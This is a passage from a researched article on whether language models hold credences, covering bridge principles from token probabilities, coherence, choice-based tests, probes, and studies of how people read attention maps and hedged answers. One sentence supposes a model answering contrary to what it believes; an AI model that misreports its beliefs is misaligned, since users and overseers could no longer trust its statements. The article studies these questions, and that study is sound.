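The network is the same in every row. If it has a credence about the film, that credence should be in its weights and activations, and the user's settings shouldn't change it.

Keeling and Street reply to their own objection. The temperature used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the network so its probabilities at that temperature would fit the text. The matching choice for top-p is to sample from the full distribution. Keeling and Street accept that these settings remove the distortion, but still see no positive reason to think the spread of answers reflects a credence.

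The reply works best for base models. Reinforcement learning can push the probability of the favoured answer towards 1 even when the evidence for it is modest, and using the training temperature doesn't undo that. Nakkiran and colleagues have since explained why next-token training should make how often a model's answers agree match how often they are correct. But this explains only calibration, and a model's answers could be calibrated without any inner state that works as a belief.

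### From tokens to propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but credences are degrees of belief in propositions, so Keeling and Street look for a "bridge principle" that derives credences from token probabilities. The simplest one equates the model's credence that Fincher directed Fight Club with the probability it assigns to "Yes" after the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the proposition. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative answers fixes that, but some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for affirmative and negative answers don't sum to one.

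An obvious repair is to divide by the total for affirmations and denials together. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose this ratio as a definition of a model's credence:

$$cr(p)=\frac{A(p)}{A(p)+D(p)}$$

A(p) is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes when someone asks whether p is true, and D(p) is the total for all the ways of saying no. The underlying idea is called the *Minimal Assent Connection*.

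Suppose the affirmations have a total probability of 0.60, the denials 0.15, "probably" 0.20 and everything else 0.05. The credence is then 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Keeling and Street reject the ratio because it discards the 0.20. They argue that "probably" expresses a good attitude to the proposition, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes.

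Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out of their definition of credence. They treat "I'm quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own state. Researchers can test whether the comment fits the credence only if they have measured the credence without the comment. Leaving hedges out is reasonable when they are rare. But if a model gave "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.97, "yes" 0.02 and "no" 0.01, the definition would yield a credence of 0.67 from 3% of the distribution.

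Another difficulty is that the chance of saying yes isn't the same as strength of belief. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will say yes every time if they have to answer yes or no. A model that has learned to give the most likely answer would do the same, and the ratio would put its credence near 1.

The probability can also change when the same question is worded differently, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" instead of the shorter question. Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between the two wordings. Hofweber and colleagues add that their definition covers only "revealed belief", so it would fail for a model that answered contrary to what it believed.

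### Should a model's credences be coherent?

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require, for example, that the credences in p and in not-p sum to one. The definition doesn't guarantee this, since a model might tend to say yes both when asked whether p is true and when asked whether not-p is true. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether that would be a failing. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, which is therefore *arational*.

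Their answer depends on how the model was trained. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. A base model's internal states serve to predict text. Even an accurate internal representation of the world would be a means to that end, and if the text is full of contradictions, a good predictor should reproduce them. They therefore conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states a new aim, and the norms of coherence then apply.

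In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that links truth and coherence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p. The table compares its total squared error with that of a coherent alternative.

| Credences in p and not-p | Error if p is true | Error if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the facts are. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in this way, so anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to have coherent credences.

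The claim that training supplies the aim at truth is the weak step in the argument, because human raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. The calibration results are also awkward for the argument. Base models, which have no beliefs on this view, were often better calibrated, and the further training that might give a model beliefs tended to make its calibration worse. These results don't contradict the argument, since a person can aim at truth and miss, but on this account good calibration isn't evidence of belief.

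Current models only partly meet the norms. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possibilities sum to one. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models were mostly coherent. But without written reasoning, models failed to update their probabilities accurately on new evidence.

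*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes another test, the *martingale property*, under which a coherent believer's present credence equals their expected future credence. Someone who is 70% sure now but expects to be 80% sure on average after the next observation should already be 80% sure. A 2024 study found that language models violated this property in controlled experiments.

Hofweber and colleagues point out, though, that an incoherent model may be reproducing contradictory training text rather than being irrational. To separate the two explanations, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. Its probabilities appeared to track that amount, and they take this as a sign that the norms have some effect.

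### Credences as patterns of choice

So far the discussion has treated a credence as a real inner state that helps to cause behaviour, a view that Keeling and Street call *mentalist*. *Behaviourists* regard credences as a way of describing consistent choices. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, they hold that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an observer can represent that person as maximising expected benefit given some set of credences, even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to them.

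Keeling and Street interpret researchers as mentalists, partly because researchers cite reports and probabilities as evidence, not consistent choices. More recent work does study choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected three probability judgments and 13 decisions, each as a separate output.

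Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Anyone who maximises the expected result would make the same choice when told to act if the probability is above one-third, when a missed case is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, and when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, z, could account for all 16 outputs. For decision j, their formula is

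$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where α_j and β_j set the level of z at which the model switches to acting and how sharply it switches. Because β_j is positive, a higher z always makes acting more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, z ranked the other outputs correctly 80 to 95% of the time and accounted for 60 to 90% of their variation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. They also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula without a particular format for the decision, or without a whole area, and then tested it on what they had left out. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. That effect largely disappeared in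 the strongest model.

This approach offers a way round the problem of wording. Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, so they don't need what Keeling and Street were looking for, a single question whose answer would reveal the credence. In the best models, though, the answer to a plain request for a probability captured over 90% of what z could predict.

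*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to reported probabilities, using medical diagnosis. If a report includes everything a model has inferred about a patient, the model's decision in a separate conversation should add no information about the true diagnosis. The decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. This second condition is needed because a model that reported and decided at random would pass the first. The decisions did add information, so the reports were incomplete, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

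Other evidence is less favourable. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues, who found that well-calibrated reports don't necessarily lead to consistent actions. Differences between strong and weak models may explain some of the disagreement.

A behaviourist can take these results as good evidence of credences. But a spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a series of thresholds would be perfectly predictable from one number, and few people would say it believed anything. Language models do much more than the spreadsheet because they behave this way across unrelated subjects and in response to ordinary instructions. The experiment can't settle whether this breadth turns a calculation into a belief, and Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results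 and still deny that models have beliefs.

### What an inner state would have to do

Mentalists need evidence from inside the network. Keeling and Street consider an argument that credences best explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated environment through text commands and then describing it. They think this conclusion is premature, since statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this isn't sufficient evidence of credences either, because a probe would also succeed if the model had *desires* that happened to be stronger for true statements.

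In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for an internal state that resembles belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual way to elicit honest credences from people is to pay them for accurate forecasts, and a model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence or difficulty |
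|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions the model should know | Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", often coincide with truth |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't depend on phrasing | Many properties other than truth are coherent too |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read the state the same way in every subject | The direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities |
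| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Nobody knows the model's overall procedure well enough for a complete test |

The first two criteria come partly from the failure of a well-known probe, which identified true statements with high accuracy on data that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after the probe had been trained on other negated sentences. The probe was evidently detecting something that correlated with truth in simple sentences.

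To illustrate the last criterion, they imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Suppose researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein count a model's internal state as a belief only if it is accurate on well-settled questions. This seems strange, because people can sincerely believe things that are wildly wrong. Their defence is practical, since researchers attribute beliefs partly to explain why models succeed, and a state that was mostly wrong wouldn't explain that. They use well-settled questions much as an interpreter of an unknown language starts with obvious facts, such as whether it is raining.

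The studies of confidence in earlier sections meet some of these criteria. Researchers have used probes to find information about a model's accuracy, and steering to change how often a model abstains. Uniformity is less certain, since much of this work covers one model or one kind of question. The studies also concern a model's confidence in its own answers, which is narrower than its credence in any proposition.

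Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs. They see instability as the most serious threat to the case for belief, because a small change in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have stable beliefs it doesn't always express.

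Smolin and Wilder's results partly support the first reply. They had two models reason about a case several times and repeatedly asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers within a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Answers from one line could still help predict decisions from another, so some of the credence seems to belong to the model and some to the particular conversation.

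Others think it is unnecessary to look inside the model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that people literally and reliably say that models answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. The first step is open to question, since people also say that a search engine answers questions. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs in some respects without having every feature of human beliefs.

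### Could a model be imitating a calibrated speaker?

A language model is trained on human writing, which includes many expressions of confidence and doubt. It might have learned from them that "I'm certain" follows simple questions and "I think" follows obscure ones, without estimating how likely its own answers are to be right, and good calibration alone can't rule this out.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) distinguishes conforming to a rule from having tacit knowledge of it. A network *conforms* to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. It has *tacit knowledge* of the rule if the rule describes an internal structure that causes the outputs. For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs might conform to both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. Testing it on a cat with floppy ears would show which rule, if either, it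 relies on.

To test whether a language model estimates its own confidence or copies how human speakers express theirs, researchers need cases in which the two would lead to different responses. Questions on which models and people make different mistakes could provide them. A model that copied human speakers would express doubt about questions people find hard, while a model with its own estimate would express doubt about questions it gets wrong, including ones people find easy. Researchers could also create such cases by training a model on an obscure fact until it answered reliably, without ever showing it anyone expressing confidence about that fact. The model's confidence should then rise if it has its own estimate, but stay low if it copies human speakers.

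Researchers can also test whether a state is a credence by changing it. The model's reports, bets and refusals should then all change together. Changing one should leave the others mostly unchanged if the model has merely learned separate habits of speech. An early result of this kind comes from steering experiments in Gemma 4, where a direction taken from stated confidence also changed abstention.

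Millière and Buckner describe a third test, which checks whether a mistake comes from an internal state with the wrong value. If a model produces a plural verb for a singular subject, researchers can see whether a probe reads the subject as plural, correct that state, and check whether the verb changes. For a confident mistake, they could similarly find the state that represents confidence, lower it, and see whether the model hedges, declines to answer or checks its claim.

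If a model passed all these tests, the fact that it acquired its degrees of belief by imitation would be no reason to deny that it has them. Children also learn to express doubt by copying adults. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting them. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people still track the truth in some areas.

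Another version of the objection is that the credence belongs to a character the model is playing, just as an actor can portray a hesitant detective without hesitating. But the actor also has their own beliefs, and would act on them if the theatre caught fire. For a model to be like the actor, it would need a second estimate that conflicted with the character's and sometimes determined what the model did. The claim that it has such an estimate needs separate evidence.

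### Doubt without a feeling

Although people often feel doubt, as when they worry that they left the oven on, most credences come with no such feeling. Someone may be almost certain for decades that Paris is in France and rarely feel anything about it. Keeling and Street note that one can consistently attribute credences to a model while denying that it has experiences, because a theory can explain belief by what a state does without explaining feelings in the same way.

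Uncertainty that guides action and felt uncertainty therefore call for different evidence. The main theories of mind disagree about what the second would take.

| Theory | What a model would need in order to feel doubt |
|---|---|
| Functionalism about experience | A state with the same causes and effects as felt doubt in people, including its pull on attention and later choices |
| Global workspace theory | Uncertainty that wins a place in a limited central store and becomes available to memory, planning and speech together |
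| Higher-order theories | A suitable representation of its own uncertainty as a state that it is in |
| Biological theories | The relevant processes of a brain or living body |
| Dualism | A non-physical mind or property, or a law of nature that links experience to such systems |
| Illusionism | Nothing beyond the mechanisms that lead people to judge that they have such feelings |

A state that makes a model decline questions has only part of the role in the first row. Felt doubt in people also returns after they have decided to ignore it and interrupts other tasks. An experimenter could look for this by giving a model an unrelated task after an uncertain answer, without prompting it to revisit the answer, and checking whether the uncertainty affected its work on the new task.

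Under global workspace theory, a signal that reaches several outputs would not be enough. In a transformer, later layers and later tokens can all draw on the same activations, so information is widely available by design. The theory also involves competition for limited space, so researchers would have to show that uncertainty displaces other contents when it enters the workspace.

Higher-order theories distinguish between being uncertain about who directed a film and representing oneself as uncertain about it. Splitting probability between two directors is at most the first. A model's internal estimate of its own accuracy comes closer to the second, but an estimate of the question's difficulty could serve the same function without representing anything about the model.

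If biological theories of consciousness are right, no result from a language model running on ordinary chips could show that it feels doubt, however well its uncertainty guided its behaviour. A dualist could accept every experimental result and still be unsure, because dualism leaves open which physical systems have experiences. An illusionist would reject the question as most people mean it and ask instead whether an internal mechanism makes the model judge that it feels doubt.

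## What do people conclude from attention maps and confidence statements?

People usually read an attention map or a confidence statement to make a decision, such as whether to accept an answer or check it first. A map can mislead them by highlighting the words a person would have chosen when the model's output depended on others. A fluent, assured answer can also persuade them that the model knows something when its probabilities give little support for it.

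### Do maps help people predict a model's mistakes?

If a map shows how a model works, people who have studied several maps should be better at predicting when the model will be right. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this using a network that identified birds in photographs and 180 people with no background in computer vision. They divided the participants into nine groups. Every group first saw photographs with the network's predictions, and eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. The participants then judged which images the network would get right.

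Five groups saw maps that highlighted regions of the photograph. The study scored trust and reliance by how well participants predicted the network's successes and failures, and these groups' scores didn't differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation worked significantly better than the maps. One reported how much a concept such as stripes had mattered, and the other described a change to the image that would have changed the answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants gave the five kinds of map average usefulness ratings of 1.5 to 2.1, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three other kinds of explanation. The maps also didn't help people tell which of three networks was the most reliable.

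The paper's title is an overstatement, because the bird network was a convolutional network, an older design without attention weights. The maps came from attribution methods such as LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. The result is still relevant to attention heatmaps because they give readers the same kind of information. Both kinds of map highlight parts of the input without showing how the network used them.

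### Highlighted words in a medical database

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, used a transformer's attention weights. They worked with Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform that many physicians use to find medical research. Clinicians need to know each article's study design because systematic reviews and randomised trials count as the strongest evidence.

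The researchers built a browser extension that displayed a transformer's predicted category for an article, its probability, and the abstract with highlighted words. The highlights came from the last layer's attention weights, averaged over all heads. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles and rated the displays from 1 to 5.

The experts gave the highlighted words low ratings. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 when the extension shaded the background of each word and 1.75 when it drew a bar under the word. Both displays showed the same kind of weight, so the difference reflects the design of the display and not how well the weights explained the prediction. The experts rated the predicted probability above 4 on average for every type of article.

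These ratings measure how helpful the displays seemed, not whether the experts classified articles more accurately. The experts might have rated an overconfident probability just as highly. They also had reason to check the predictions, since in testing only 83% of the articles the model labelled as randomised trials actually were. The extension was a study tool, so this case shows how attention weights can reach people who make medical judgments, but not that doctors routinely use them.

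### When a map agrees with the expert

Researchers can also assess a map by comparing it with what a person considers important. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) had medical experts draw a box around the diseased area in 50 images from each of four datasets. A map scored a hit if its point of highest attention fell inside the box. The table compares networks trained only on the medical images with networks first trained to classify ordinary photographs.

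| Images | Medical images only: accuracy | Hits | Photographs first: accuracy | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 96.0% | 96% | 99.7% | 36% |
| Breast tumours | 74.6% | 18% | 78.9% | 30% |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 69.3% | 98% | 85.3% | 88% |
| Bone abnormalities | 70.2% | 40% | 80.6% | 94% |

Pretraining the network on photographs made it more accurate on all four datasets, but its maps agreed with the experts less often on two of them. Some hits were also easy to get, because the boxes for the oesophagus and bone images often covered a large area. Chung and colleagues warn that a few selected examples can make almost any method look good or bad.

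An attention map's agreement with an expert measures its plausibility. Suppose a network detects tumours partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight that corner and be scored as a mismatch with the expert. Kadem and Zheng point out that a faithful explanation need not look plausible. Anyone who discards odd-looking maps may therefore discard the ones that reveal a fault in the network.

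Studies of text give similar reasons for caution. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that for two older types of network, attention closer to that of human readers was associated with better performance. The relationship didn't hold for XLNet, a transformer, although XLNet performed best.

Developers can also train a model to produce attention maps that look plausible to people. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) tested three ways to do this, including training the attention weights to match words that people had marked. All three made the maps somewhat more plausible, but certain instructions to the people marking the words may have made the classifier less accurate. After such training, a plausible map may show only that the training worked.

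### What people think a model knows

Chatbot users usually have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. Across two experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's answer probabilities. For trivia questions, they used the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. The table shows AUROC when participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

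| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The gap between how well people and the models' own probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence over a wide range, which makes the separation easier for the probabilities.

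In the second experiment, the models' explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Participants' confidence followed the wording, as it should. But it also rose with length, apparently because they took length as a sign of accuracy, even though longer explanations didn't help them identify wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

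Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its probabilities by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which one is right.

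Having an answer available can also change how sure people are of themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice nearly doubled participants' confidence, and that people who could consult an AI rarely declined to answer. Paying them for accuracy didn't make them decline more often.

### When does a hedge help?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and answered correctly more often, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

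Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and AI advice with confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved their decisions by 20%. High scores made people more likely to accept advice even when it was wrong, and misleadingly low scores led them to reject good advice.

A hedge therefore has to appear on the answers that warrant it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one that fits. The 210 participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept the AI's choices, in most conditions without seeing them.

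When the AI sent its usual messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong choices. With these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

However, the researchers could place those hedges accurately only because they already knew which choices were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which identified errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

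The level of detail also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers and varied how they displayed the model's uncertainty. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Display of uncertainty | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole response | 65.7% | 61.7% |
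| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlights on improbable words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting improbable words significantly increased agreement, perhaps because readers assumed the other words had been verified. But a word can be highly probable just because the grammar requires it, even if the sentence is false. Detailed uncertainty information can evidently replace the checking its designers hoped to encourage. When people saw a score for each reasoning step, they were less likely to check the answer elsewhere, and web searches fell from 34% of questions to 25%.

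Readers also interpret the same degree of hedging differently in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who answered in that language and in English. Participants saw a trivia question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

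On average, participants relied on about 65% of answers with strongly confident openings. In a separate test on exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this did little to protect readers because they were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that people rely on a confident but wrong answer by multiplying the share of confident answers that people rely on by the share of such answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5%, in English and 0.789 × 0.149, or 11.7%, in Japanese. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different questions and the calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements that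 don't mention confidence.

### How to report the numbers

Many overclaims disappear when a writer names the measurement. The sentences on the right below use invented figures.

| Overclaim | What a measurement could support |
|---|---|
| "The model cared about this word." | "This head put 0.6 of its weight on this word." |
| "It rejected the film because of *waste*." | "Blanking *waste* raised the probability of a positive label from 0.01 to 0.40." |
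| "The system looked at the tumour." | "The point of highest attention fell inside the expert's box in 15 of 50 images." |
| "The model is 90% sure." | "The model wrote '90%' when asked. Answers with that figure were right 70% of the time on this test." |
| "It knew it was wrong." | "A probe of its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70." |

Unlike the first row, the second reports an intervention, so the writer can reasonably say that the word influenced the output. For a probability, readers also need to know the prompt and the temperature.

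### Are mental terms useful shorthand?

The longer sentences are tiring to read, and mental terms can convey a pattern that is hard to see in a list of scores. *Explaining Explanations* (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, 2026) studied how a French language model distinguished news from opinion in 1,000 articles. It says the model "attends to" signs of reported speech in news and to first-person pronouns in opinion pieces. A linguist can recognise those as conventions of the two genres and then look for cases where the model applies them wrongly.

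Mental terms can also be better at changing what readers do. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the earlier study of medical questions found that "I'm not sure, but…" reduced misplaced reliance more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. If a model declines more questions when its confidence is low, as the abstention experiments suggest, "unsure" fairly describes part of its behaviour.

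The main objection to shorthand such as "attends to" and "knows" is that readers can't tell which measurement it replaces. Escouflaire and colleagues produce their "attention maps" with layer-wise relevance propagation, so "attends to" in their paper doesn't refer to attention weights. Steyvers and colleagues explain that they measure what a model "knows" by token probability. But in UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers speaks of a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", and a reader could easily take "know" to mean much more than a token probability.

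People may also overestimate how confident machines are. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* describes seven experiments in which observers judged an AI to be more confident than a human who behaved identically.

Writers can avoid much of the confusion over measurements by defining shorthand at its first use. For example, a writer can define "unsure" as "gave its answer a probability below 0.5" and use it that way for the rest of the article. This works less well for "cared about", because an attention weight doesn't measure caring, and defining it that way would only hide that.
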